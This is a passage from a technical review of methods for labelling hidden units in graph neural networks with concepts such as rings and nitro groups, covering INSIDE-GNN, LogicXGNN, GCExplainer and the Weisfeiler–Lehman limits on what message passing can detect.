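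The scoring rule makes high scores likely when a unit and a concept both cover most nodes. If a unit is active at all 100 nodes of a graph and a concept holds at 99 of them, the intersection over union is 0.99, even though the unit does not single out any motif. The score does not correct for how common a concept is, so a perfect score for a degree threshold in IMDB-Binary is impressive only if a fair number of nodes fall on each side of the threshold. Scoring the same concept against a shuffled copy of the unit's map would show how much of the score comes from frequency alone.

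Lu and colleagues also object that one formula, "more than four neighbours, none of which has exactly one neighbour", appeared for both classes of BAMultiShapes, with scores of 0.556 and 0.517. This objection is weaker because the formulas describe what units respond to, and two units can respond to similar nodes while their readout weights favour different classes, as units 21 and 12 do in IMDB-Binary. The repeated formula does show that a list of concepts is not a rule for telling the classes apart.

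### Is unit 0 a ring detector?

The MUTAG vocabulary has no concept for rings, and any formula for unit 0 can mention only atom types, neighbours and numbers of neighbours. For example, "carbon with at least two carbon neighbours" holds for every carbon in benzene, but also for the middle carbon of propane, which is a chain. Most carbons in MUTAG are in rings, because its molecules come from a study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. A person who looks at the unit's maps sees highlighted rings and calls the unit a ring detector, but the search has not tested this interpretation.

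The network cannot always distinguish rings from chains. In a three-layer GIN without bond types, a carbon in benzene has the same activations as the middle carbon of heptane, a chain of seven carbons. Both atoms have two carbon neighbours, which have two carbon neighbours each. The ends of the chain are three steps from the middle, so the network would need a fourth layer for their missing neighbours to affect the middle atom. No unit in the MUTAG network can therefore mark rings correctly in every molecule, though one can in molecules without long chains.

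In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph networks with hand-set weights, each of which detects one known chemical motif. They used only motifs without rings because of such limits of message passing.

A search can return only formulas that its vocabulary can express, and rings are one case of this limit. It also returns a best formula even when the vocabulary lacks the right concept. A low score may therefore mean that the unit has no clear meaning or that its meaning is missing from the vocabulary.

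### Training length and depth

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks for between 1 and 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged each last-layer unit's best score. The average generally fell with longer training. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but clearly different average scores. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy rose during the first 50 epochs with little loss in score. After that, the scores dropped sharply and accuracy hardly improved. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that there may be a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which could be worth considering during training.

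The result also means that a high score cannot show that training produced a detector for the concept, since networks that have barely begun to learn have units with high scores too. Even random weights make units respond to local structure. Duvenaud and colleagues compared a graph network with large random weights to circular fingerprints, a standard way of recording which fragments a molecule contains. Distances between molecules under the two methods had a correlation of 0.823. Scores may therefore fall because units start as simple functions of atom types and neighbours and become more complicated as they learn, without becoming less meaningful.

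Depth had a similar effect. In ten-layer networks trained on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the average score fell from layer to layer, and the last layer typically scored lower than the last layer of the shallower networks. The deep networks were also less accurate. Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect oversmoothing, in which the activations at different nodes become more alike with each round of message passing.

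The vocabulary could explain part of this decline. In the MUTAG list, is(N) depends only on the node itself, next-to(O) on its neighbours, and nb-degree-is(1) on nodes up to two steps away. Joining these concepts with AND, OR and NOT does not extend their reach. A unit in the tenth layer can depend on atoms ten steps away, so it could respond precisely to a large motif and still get a low score. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from oversmoothing, but repeating it with concepts that reach further in later layers would help.

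### Explaining a whole class

Unit labels can also serve as an explanation of a class, that is, of the patterns that lead a network to predict it on any graph. Xuanyuan and colleagues select the units whose readout weight for the class is positive and list the best formula for each. They add a picture of the graph on which the unit reaches its highest activation. (They propose other measures for how much each unit contributes to a prediction.)

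They compared these lists with the output of a method that uses no hidden units. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, search for a graph to which the network gives the highest possible probability for the class. An edge is either present or absent, so gradients cannot adjust the graph directly. XGNN instead trains a second network, the generator, by reinforcement learning. At each step, the generator picks a node of the current graph and connects it to another node or to a new one. The reward for the step is

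R = p(c) − 1/ℓ + λ₁ · F + λ₂ · V

Here p(c) is the predicted probability of class c for the new graph, and ℓ is the number of classes. With two classes, p(c) − 1/ℓ is positive only if p(c) is above 0.5. The generator completes the graph ten times from its current state, and F is the average of p(c) − 1/ℓ over the completed graphs. V is negative if the graph breaks a rule, for example if an atom has more bonds than its valency allows. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. If R is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

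Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on a network that detected cycles in graphs with 97.8% accuracy. The graphs XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class always contained cycles, and those for the other class never did. On MUTAG, graphs for the mutagenic class often had carbon rings and nitro groups. Chlorine was common in graphs for the non-mutagenic class, but when XGNN started from other atoms, it also generated graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. A generated graph is one example of what the network assigns to a class, so a reader can easily infer a false rule from it.

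Xuanyuan and colleagues had less success with XGNN. On their MUTAG network, the graphs it generated for the mutagenic class had no carbon rings. On IMDB-Binary, it generated no graph that scored above 0.8 for romance, and only single-node graphs for action. They argue that unit labels are better because each concept is separate and has a formula and a score, and because the pictures show real graphs from the dataset.

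The missing rings are weak evidence against XGNN, because the two studies explained different networks. For MUTAG, Yuan and colleagues used GCN layers and mean pooling, while Xuanyuan and colleagues used GIN layers and sum pooling. Under sum pooling, each additional atom of a favourable kind can raise the score, so the graph with the highest score may look nothing like a real molecule. In that case, the strange graph accurately describes what the network scores highly. The claim that formulas leave less room for human bias rests on side-by-side pictures rather than a test with readers. The name "ring detector" shows that readers add their own interpretation to formulas too.

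Generated graphs have the clear advantage that anyone can feed one to the network and confirm that it gets a high score for the class. A list of formulas can't be checked this way because, as Lu and colleagues point out, it does not specify how the concepts combine to produce a prediction.

### Wider vocabularies

Later studies have replaced short lists of atom types and neighbours with richer concepts. In *GCI*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023) let an expert write a concept as any function that returns true or false for a graph. One of their functions checks for an attached square, which the MUTAG vocabulary could not express. They also wrote functions for chemical functional groups and applied them to a network that predicts whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. A classifier given only the outputs of these functions reached an AUROC of 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and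 1 is perfect) on the same task.

The functions in GCI describe groups of graphs that another method has extracted from the network, not single units. GCI measures agreement as the share of graphs in a group for which the function is true. This favours uninformative concepts such as "contains carbon", which would get a perfect score for every group of organic molecules.

Chemists have a notation called SMARTS that can describe almost any molecular substructure, including rings. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) uses it to label features inside a model that reads molecules as text. Each concept is an atom, an atom in a substructure, or a whole substructure. This distinction would also help with the nitro group, because "nitrogen in a nitro group" and "nitro group" would become separate concepts with different masks.

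*Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for units that indicate whether a molecule contains a common functional group, again in a model that reads text. It reports the F1 score of the best single unit for each group. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged molecules that have the group) and recall (the share of molecules with the group that the unit flags). A rule that flags every molecule has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of molecules with the group. The last column below gives this value.

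| Group | Molecules with the group | Best single unit | Flagging every molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Primary amine | 8.6% | 0.431 | 0.159 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The unit with the highest F1, which is matched with alkyl carbon, does no better than a rule that ignores the molecule. The best units for the rare groups carry some information, but no single unit comes close to detecting one of these groups reliably. The vocabulary's patterns for these groups are exact, so they don't explain the weak matches.

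### Automatic labels

Other methods reduce the work of writing and checking concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which is not specific to graph networks, uses a model to produce the concept masks that people previously drew. A user can inspect the resulting formulas, add or remove concepts, and run the search again. For molecules, a program can compute the masks exactly, so the harder task is choosing the concepts.

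TreeX, a method by Lu and colleagues, uses no templates. It groups nodes with similar last-layer activations and shows a typical subgraph for each group. On Mutagenicity, it found separate groups for nitro and amine substructures. *GnnXemplar* (2025) selects typical nodes for each class and has a language model describe them. Both methods automate the description, but they describe node groups or classes, so neither identifies which unit responds to a motif.

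Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, add a layer to the network and train it to predict selected concepts. A sparse linear layer then computes the class scores from these predictions. The meaning of each number in the added layer is fixed in advance, so it does not need to be labelled afterwards. This is useful for building a new network, but it does not explain the units of an existing one.

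The most direct test of single units against a richer concept comes from weather forecasting. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, DeepMind's graph network with 40,962 nodes spread over the globe. They took a dataset in which people had marked the areas of real tropical cyclones and mapped these areas onto GraphCast's nodes. This produced a node mask for a concept that no short formula over neighbours could define. They then fitted classifiers that each use the activation of one unit in the eighth of sixteen layers to predict whether a node lies in a cyclone.

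The best single unit matched cyclones with an F1 of 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random. A coin toss would score around 0.0002, because only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so the unit carries a little information but is useless as a detector. One feature that combined several units of the same layer reached 0.48 and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida as it made landfall in 2021.

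## What if several units carry a motif together?

A network can detect a motif without having a single unit for it. Suppose one unit is active at every nitrogen and another at every atom with at least two oxygen neighbours. The two are active together only at a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours, as in a nitro group. A search that scores units one at a time would rate both as poor nitro detectors, because the first also responds to amines and the second to the carbon of a carboxylic acid.

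### Rules over sets of units

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues look for such sets of units with INSIDE-GNN. The method treats each hidden layer separately and first turns the layer's activations into a table of zeros and ones called the activation matrix. The table has a row for every node of every graph in the dataset and a column for every unit in the layer. An entry is 1 if the unit's activation at that node is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

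An activation rule, written A → c, pairs a set of units A with a class c. A graph matches the rule if at least one of its nodes activates every unit in A, whether or not other units are active there. A molecule with an amine at one end and a carboxylic acid at the other activates both units in the example above, but at different atoms, so it doesn't match. The rule's support consists of the matching graphs that the network assigns to class c. INSIDE-GNN uses the network's predictions rather than the true labels because it is meant to explain the network.

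A layer of 20 units has more than a million possible subsets. In many of them, the units are active together only because each one is active almost everywhere, so the method needs a way to rank the subsets.

### Measuring how surprising a rule is

INSIDE-GNN compares each rule with a background model, which gives a probability P(v,k) that unit k is active at node v. At first, the model uses only the number of nodes at which each unit is active and the number of units active at each node. Many tables of probabilities fit these totals, and INSIDE-GNN chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions.

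The information content of a rule is

IC(A → c) = Σ_G max_v Σ_k −log₂ P(v,k)

The first sum runs over the graphs in the support, and the last over the units in A. If several nodes of a graph match, only the most surprising one counts. A unit that is active nearly everywhere has probabilities close to 1 and adds almost nothing.

Adding units to a rule raises the information per graph but makes the rule harder to read. INSIDE-GNN therefore divides the information by a description length of 0.6 times the number of units plus 1. It then subtracts the same quotient for the graphs of the other class, to favour rules specific to one class. Weights compensate for classes of unequal size.

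Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the measure with four small graphs and a layer of six units. Units 1 and 6 are both active at two nodes of the first graph and one node of the second. The network assigns these two graphs to class 1. No node in the two class 0 graphs activates both units. The background probabilities for the two units are 0.72 and 0.34 in the first graph and 0.99 and 0.47 in the second, so

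- information = 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits
- description length = 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2
- interest = 3.13/2.2 − 0 = 1.42

The example seems to contain a mistake. Unit 1 is active at 5 of the 21 nodes, so its background probabilities should add up to 5, but in the example they add up to more than 13. The rest of the arithmetic follows the method.

Unit 1 alone would separate the two classes just as well, since it is never active in the class 0 graphs. The pair still gets a higher score because unit 6 adds surprise. A unit can therefore appear in a rule without being needed to separate the classes.

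Once INSIDE-GNN has found the best rule, it sets the probabilities of the rule's units to 1 at every matching node. Since log 1 = 0, the rule's interest drops to 0, and overlapping rules score only for what they add. For example, units 1, 2 and 6 are active together at two nodes of the first graph, but only unit 2 would now add information there to a rule with these three units. The method then searches again. In the experiments, it stopped at ten rules per layer and class, or earlier if no remaining rule had an interest above 10.

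The search builds each set one unit at a time. For each partial set, it computes an upper bound on the interest of all larger sets containing it, and abandons the branch if the bound is below the best value so far. It also considers only sets where adding any unit would lose a supporting graph. This avoids listing many variants of one rule, but a rule then includes units that merely accompany the others.

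The interest score also does not distinguish a rule made of duplicate units from one whose units each supply a different part of the motif, as in the example with nitrogen and two oxygens. The background model treats units as independent, but two near copies are active together far more often than independent units would be, so they look informative as a pair. A rule could consist of such duplicates, since Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three rough nitro detectors in one layer.

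### From a list of units to a motif

Readers can't interpret a rule such as "units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 → house" without a description of the nodes that match it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe these nodes in two ways.

The first uses numbers that describe a node's position in the graph. These include its degree (how many neighbours it has), the number of triangles it is in, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined) and its betweenness (how often it lies on shortest paths between other nodes). It also uses sums and means over the neighbourhood. A search then looks for ranges of these numbers that separate matching nodes from others.

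The second way looks for a subgraph that is common around the matching nodes. In layer L, the positive examples are the regions within L steps of each matching node, so the search cannot return a pattern larger than the unit's receptive field. The negative examples are the graphs in which no node matches.

Both searches rate a description by its weighted relative accuracy:

quality = (share of examples that fit the description) × (share of positives among those that fit − share of positives overall)

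A perfect description of half the examples scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the highest possible value.

The clearest result comes from BA2, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs. Half contain a ring of five nodes, and the other half a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The six-unit rule above holds in 474 graphs that the network assigns to the house class and in only 16 that it assigns to the ring class. The nodes that match the rule are best described as having two neighbours and being in no triangle but next to a node in one. In a house, such a node is a bottom corner of the square. The description has a quality of 0.24.

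Despite this high quality, the description could pick out many wrong nodes in whole graphs. A value of 0.24 is possible only if roughly half of the compared nodes match the rule, whereas floor nodes make up about 4% of all nodes in BA2. With equal numbers of matching and other nodes, 0.24 means that the description fits 96 percentage points more of the matching nodes than of the others. If it fitted even 4% of the others, it would pick out about as many wrong nodes as right ones across all the graphs. The description also doesn't mention the square, although it suits BA2, where the triangle is part of a house.

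The best rule for the ring has ten units and is less specific. It holds in 506 graphs of the ring class but also in 137 of the house class. It describes a node that has no triangle nearby and whose degree and neighbours' degrees add up to 7. This fits a ring node next to the one where the ring joins the rest of the graph, since its own degree is 2 and its neighbours have degrees 2 and 3.

On Mutagen, the subgraph search returned several fragments that chemists associate with mutagenicity, including the nitro group, part of an aromatic amine, and six carbons from a larger ring system. All of them occur in real molecules, whereas only one of 40 graphs XGNN generated for the same network did. The search returned the same subgraph for several rules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network may have redundant units, that the rules may describe the same fragment starting from different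 atoms, or that subgraphs may be too crude to express the difference between the rules.

They also acknowledge that this step examines only the dataset and never runs the network on the description it finds. A later method, DISCERN, from *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022), does use the network. It builds a graph step by step, searching for one whose activations come close to the pattern in the rule. The score used in the search also includes a term that keeps the graph's mix of node labels similar to the dataset's. In *Improving the Quality of Rule-Based GNN Explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues look for the most specific graph that triggers each rule and study faster, approximate ways of finding the rules.

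### How much of the network the rules capture

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a GCN with three layers of 20 units on BA2 and on five sets of real molecules and proteins. To test whether the rules represent the network as a whole, they counted how many nodes in each graph match each rule and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts alone.

| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Network's test accuracy | Rules found | Mining time (seconds) | Tree's agreement with the network |
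|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 25 | 0.97 | 20 | 180 | 0.98 |
| Aids | 16 | 0.99 | 60 | 5,160 | 0.96 |
| BBBP | 24 | 0.79 | 60 | 6,000 | 0.89 |
| Mutagen | 30 | 0.79 | 60 | 41,940 | 0.87 |
| DD | 268 | 0.69 | 47 | 212,400 | 0.86 |
| Proteins | 39 | 0.77 | 29 | 8,220 | 0.87 |

These figures are better than guessing, though by less than they may seem. In Aids, 80% of the graphs belong to one class and the network is almost always right, so a tree that always predicted that class would agree with the network about 80% of the time. A useful comparison would be a tree built on randomly chosen sets of units, because a layer's activations contain much of the information the network uses for its prediction, however the units are grouped.

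The agreement also applies only to the rules as lists of units, not to the descriptions people read, such as "a floor node".

Mining takes between three minutes and two and a half days, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say shows that mining is feasible, but not that it is practical. However, mining happens only once per network, and explaining a single prediction afterwards takes 8 to 84 milliseconds.

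INSIDE-GNN also builds masks from its rules, as in the mutagenicity comparison in the second section. A mask can contain only the matching nodes, or also their surroundings, with or without weights that decrease with distance. Fidelity measures how much predictions change when the masked part is removed. INSIDE-GNN's average gain in fidelity over the best competing method was 231% when measured by predicted probability and 207% by changes of class.

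The comparison favours INSIDE-GNN because the experimenters reported the fidelity of the rule whose mask scored highest. Methods that produce one mask per graph don't allow this selection. On BA2 and DD, removing the mask changed every positive prediction but far fewer negative ones, since deleting nodes cannot, for example, turn a ring into a house.

As in the earlier comparison, INSIDE-GNN's results were weaker for infidelity, the change in the prediction when only the masked part remains. It did very well on BA2, but GNNExplainer did better on the other datasets. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to building each mask from a single rule, which is not enough when a prediction depends on several patterns. The rules for Mutagen and BBBP were also less specific to one class than those for BA2.

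### Frequent sets and shallow trees

*ActiMine-GNN* (Raj and Mileo) replaces the slow search with FP-growth, a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together, such as goods in shopping baskets. Each node is a basket, and its active units are the items. A unit counts as active if its value is above a threshold, which Raj and Mileo choose on validation data and which need not be 0.

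FP-growth returns all sets of units that are active together at more than a minimum share of nodes (between 1% and 10%). The method drops any set contained in a larger set with the same frequency. It ranks the rest by how well their presence in a graph predicts a class, and keeps at most 100 per layer. A decision tree with at most four levels then classifies graphs by the share of nodes at which each set is active. Each path through the tree is a rule. For example, one rule for BA2 predicts the ring class if sets 13 and 27 each occur at one or more nodes.

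The method found 8 to 15 rules per layer on BA2, Aids and BBBP. Raj and Mileo measure fidelity as the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when only the masked nodes remain, the opposite of the removal test above. The results for the second layer were:

| Dataset | ActiMine-GNN: fidelity | Nodes kept | GNNExplainer: fidelity | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.94 | 18% | 0.38 | 61% |
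| Aids | 0.91 | 15% | 0.49 | 50% |
| BBBP | 0.88 | 17% | 0.50 | 50% |

Preserving a class with fewer nodes should be harder, so the lead is notable. But the evaluation leaves out graphs to which no rule applies and uses, for each graph, whichever type of mask gives the highest fidelity. The reported "infidelity" is 1 minus fidelity, so it is not separate evidence that the network needs the masked nodes. The text also gives 94% as the share of ring graphs whose prediction changes when the highlighted node is deleted, which would be a different experiment.

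Two choices affect what the rules can explain. As the formulas are written, the tree learns the graphs' true labels rather than the network's predictions, and on BBBP the two differ for about a fifth of the test graphs. FP-growth finds only frequent sets, so it misses any set active at fewer than 1% of nodes, however strongly that set indicates a class. INSIDE-GNN gives more weight to rare activations. Raj and Mileo compare their method only with methods that mark nodes or edges, so we don't know how much it loses by giving up the exhaustive search.

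### Logical rules tied to subgraphs

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LOGICXGNN*, attach each activation pattern to a shape from the start, instead of looking for a description afterwards. Their method, LogicXGNN, works in four steps:

1. A decision tree learns to predict the network's output from the pooled activations of the last layer. The units it uses, with their thresholds, count as informative.
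2. Each node gets one bit per informative unit, 1 if its activation reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. It also gets a code for the shape of its receptive field, ignoring node features. The bits and the code together form a predicate, a property that a node either has or lacks.
3. A second decision tree predicts the network's output from the predicates that occur in each graph. Its paths give logical rules, such as "if predicate 3 occurs, the class is 1".
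4. Where predicates share a shape but differ in their bits, further trees look for features that tell them apart, such as the type of the central atom.

In a small example with five graphs, the first tree uses only one unit, with a threshold of 0.18. This yields six predicates, one of which is enough to separate the classes. Only that predicate has the shape of a node with two neighbours, so the final rule assigns a graph to class 1 if it has such a node.

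Geng and colleagues object to measuring a rule's accuracy before translating its symbols into subgraphs. They found that GraphTrail, an earlier rule-based method, had 97% agreement with the network on BBBP when measured with its internal symbols, but only 50% when measured with the subgraphs it shows to users. None of those subgraphs occurred in a real molecule, so the rules did no better than always naming one class. Both figures either give the classes equal weight or come from a comparable test of agreement with the network. LogicXGNN reached 85% on BBBP when measured with subgraphs. On four other datasets it scored between 74% and 83%, compared with 35% to 80% for GraphTrail. It took about ten minutes on Mutagenicity, while GraphTrail took more than five hours.

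The method also recovered the rule behind BAMultiShapes, in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three motifs: a house, a wheel and a grid. Some of the pairs appeared in trees of depth 5, and the complete rule appeared at depth 10. It is less clear that this explains the network, which was only 80.5% accurate on the dataset and so does not follow the true rule exactly. The shape codes come from the data rather than the hidden units, so a tree could find the rule with little help from the activations. Comparison with a tree built on the shapes alone would show how much the units add.

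LogicXGNN's list of informative units can also omit units that carry a motif. If three units detect nitro groups equally well, a decision tree needs only one of them and can leave out the others. The thresholds are also questionable for single nodes, because the first tree learns them from averages over whole graphs. Two graphs of 20 nodes can both have an average activation of 0.2, one with 0.2 at every node and the other with 4 at one node and 0 at the rest. With a threshold of 0.18, the first graph has 20 active nodes and the second has one.

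### Clusters of whole activation vectors

A simpler way to find motifs that several units carry is to compare nodes by all their activations at once. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) takes each node's activations in the last message-passing layer and uses k-means to sort the nodes into k groups, placing each node in the group with the nearest average. For each group, it shows the user the five nodes closest to the average, together with the nodes within n steps of them. The user chooses k and n.

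One test of the method used BA-Shapes, a single graph of 700 nodes, including 80 houses attached to the rest. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the rest. With ten groups, the method separated these positions and also distinguished nodes on the side of the house where it connects to the rest from those on the far side. A decision tree given only a node's group predicted its class with an accuracy of 0.964, compared with 0.956 for the network. With five groups, the tree's accuracy was 0.810.

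On Mutagenicity, the tree reached 0.713 and the network 0.869. On BA-Community, which joins two graphs like BA-Shapes, the tree reached 0.678 and the network 0.990. Magister and colleagues attribute the gap on BA-Community to the many nodes outside the houses, which took up most of the groups.

None of these groups shows which units carry a house. A group's average has a value for every unit, and k-means does not indicate which values set the group apart. It couldn't do so reliably, because it depends only on the distances between nodes' activation lists. Rotating the layer, as in *Network Dissection*, changes the units but preserves every distance, so k-means can return the same groups for layers with entirely different units. An activation rule, by contrast, specifies which units it uses and changes when they change.

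Kazhdan and colleagues note that the method also assigns every sample to exactly one group, whereas a node can match several activation rules. A ring carbon next to a nitro group can therefore be counted under both motifs only with activation rules.

*Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas by building the grouping into the network before training. A function scales each node's activations to between 0 and 1, and nodes with the same pattern of values above and below 0.5 form a group. With m units there can be up to 2ᵐ groups, so the user doesn't have to choose how many. A person can also correct a node's pattern and see the prediction change. But the method requires training a new network, as do other models that are interpretable by design.

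### What a yes-or-no activation leaves out

Activation rules can be used to name units partly because they reduce each activation to a yes or no, which discards information. Unit a from the first section has an activation of 1 at the nitrogen of a nitro group and 2 at a nitrogen with three oxygens. Both become 1 in the activation matrix, although the second adds twice as much to the score under sum pooling. An activation of 0.01 would also become 1.

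INSIDE-GNN's rules also include only active units, so they cannot express that a motif is present where one unit is active and another is not. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest adding conditions for inactive units and for how many nodes match a rule. They found that the presence of some rules is only weakly informative about the class, but the number of matching nodes is much more informative.

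The loss can hide a motif completely. Networks A and B from the second section compute the same score, but A has a separate unit for each group, while B's units u and w mix them:

| Node | a and b in A | u and w in B | B, active above 0 | B, active above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro nitrogen | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | yes, yes | no, yes |
| Amine nitrogen | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | yes, yes | yes, no |
| Nitrogen with three oxygens | 2, 0 | 2, 4 | yes, yes | yes, yes |

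With the cut at 0, no activation rule can distinguish nitro groups from amines in B, but k-means can, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different points. The layer still contains the information, in directions that the two units share. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups again, so tuned thresholds like those of ActiMine-GNN can help. But a nitrogen with three oxygens then activates both units, and a rule cannot distinguish it from a node that has both motifs.

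## Does the unit detect the motif, or something that goes with it?

A unit gets the label "ring" because its activations coincide with rings in some collection of graphs, but other properties may coincide with rings in the same graphs. For example, a unit that responds to any carbon with two carbon neighbours can look like a ring detector in MUTAG. The property it responds to is called a proxy for the motif. The network's architecture rules out some labels without an experiment.

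### What no unit can tell apart

As the first section showed, no unit can distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes have the same features. Suppose every node starts with the value 1 and, in each layer, adds its two neighbours' values to its own. Every node in both graphs then has the value 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. A GAT's attention weights don't help, because a weighted average of equal values is that same value. Pooling doesn't help either, because both graphs have six nodes.

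The Weisfeiler–Lehman bound from the first section extends this argument to other graphs. The test first colours each node by its features. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours had the same collection of colours. The test distinguishes two graphs if their colour counts differ after some round. A message-passing layer likewise updates a node using only its own activations and the collection of its neighbours' activations. Two nodes with the same colour after t rounds therefore have the same activations in every unit after t layers, whatever the weights. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, extend the bound to graphs with edge features, such as bond types.

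This limit affects some real molecules. Biphenyl consists of two benzene rings joined by a bond, and heptalene of two seven-membered carbon rings that share a bond. Both have the formula C₁₂H₁₀. Each has two carbons with three carbon neighbours, and the test can't distinguish these or the other ten carbons from their counterparts in the other molecule, however many rounds it runs. If the network ignores bond types, every unit has the same collection of activations on both molecules, so no unit can detect six-membered rings correctly in all molecules. Bond types can distinguish the two, because chemistry software usually marks the bonds of benzene rings as aromatic.

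Chen and colleagues note that the test distinguishes almost all pairs of different graphs. A unit can therefore mark six-membered rings perfectly in one dataset, but whether it does depends on which other graphs the dataset contains.

### Which motifs a standard network can count

Chen and colleagues distinguish between counting induced copies of a pattern and counting ordinary copies. An induced copy has no edges among its nodes beyond those in the pattern, while an ordinary copy may have extra edges. For example, a triangle contains three ordinary copies of a three-node path but no induced copy.

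They prove that message-passing networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. This holds even for a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens that are not bonded to each other. If each triangle in the example above has one nitrogen and two oxygens, and the ring has the order N, O, O, N, O, O, then only the ring contains the pattern, but again no unit can tell the graphs apart. This hardly matters in chemistry, because the two oxygens of a nitro group are never bonded to each other.

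For ordinary copies, the networks can count stars, patterns in which all the other nodes are attached to one central node. A node with d neighbours is the centre of d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 stars with three arms, so the network only needs to compute this number at each node and add the results. A nitro group is a star around its nitrogen, so the theorem permits a detector for it. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Arvind and others that, without node or edge features, the test can count only stars and pairs of separate edges, which excludes rings.

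Chen and colleagues also trained networks to count. The table gives the squared error from the best of five runs, divided by the variance of the true counts, so a network that always predicts the average scores about 1.

| Network | Triangles, random graphs | Triangles, thinned regular graphs | Three-armed stars, random graphs | Three-armed stars, thinned regular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.678 | 1.82 | 0.436 | 2.63 |
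| GIN | 0.123 | 0.470 | 0.00016 | 0.00037 |
| Local Relational Pooling | 0.00016 | 0.00025 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |

GIN cannot count triangles in general, yet on the random graphs its predictions account for 88% of the variance in triangle counts. The number of edges explains much of this, because graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. Each random graph has ten nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability 0.3. By a standard calculation, the number of edges alone then accounts for about 66% of the variance. The thinned regular graphs start with the same number of neighbours at every node and then lose as many edges as they have nodes. Graphs with the same number of nodes and starting degree therefore have the same number of edges, which makes the number of edges a far less useful proxy, and GIN's error is almost four times as high.

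### Ways around the limit

Informative node features can remove the limit. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) used molecules whose input features record whether each atom is in a ring. Summing these features over all atoms, without any network, was enough to identify molecules containing aromatic rings with an AUROC of 0.972. A unit given such inputs could mark every ring correctly by copying one input number.

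Positional encodings are extra node features that describe where a node is in the graph. Common ones are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every node. For two separate triangles, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 can be 1 on one triangle and −1 on the other, but in the ring of six it must have the same value on every node. Chen and colleagues include a comparison in which adding Laplacian eigenvectors lowered a network's error on the molecules of the ZINC dataset from 0.282 to 0.214. This shows that the encodings gave the network useful information, but not that it detects rings.

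Chen and colleagues' method, Local Relational Pooling, changes the network instead. For each node, it writes the surrounding subgraph as a matrix of nodes and edges, passes the matrix to an ordinary neural network, and averages the outputs over different orders of the nodes. The matrix for a node in a triangle includes the edge between its two neighbours, which is absent in a ring of six, so the inputs differ. Higher-order networks pass messages between groups of k nodes. According to *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2020), they can count patterns of up to k nodes even before training, because each group starts with a record of which of its nodes are joined. The amount of computation grows quickly, since a graph of 100 nodes has a million ordered triples.

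Small receptive fields set a separate limit. As the third section explained, a three-layer network without ring features cannot distinguish a benzene carbon from the middle carbon of heptane. More generally, L layers cannot distinguish a node in a plain ring from the middle node of a chain of 2L + 1 nodes, so a ten-layer network has the same problem with chains of 21. Higher-order tests have depth limits too. Chen and colleagues prove that T rounds of a test on groups of k nodes cannot count induced paths of (k + 1)·2ᵀ or more nodes. For example, two rounds on triples cannot count induced paths of 16 or more nodes.

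If unit 0 in Xuanyuan and colleagues' three-layer MUTAG network marks rings reliably, its reliability must depend partly on which molecules MUTAG contains. Several kinds of test can expose such a proxy.

### Held-out graphs

Xuanyuan and colleagues score concepts on the training graphs. For each unit, the search tries thousands of combinations of formula and threshold and keeps the best, so the winning score may be partly luck. Choosing the formula and threshold on some graphs and scoring them on others would remove this bias.

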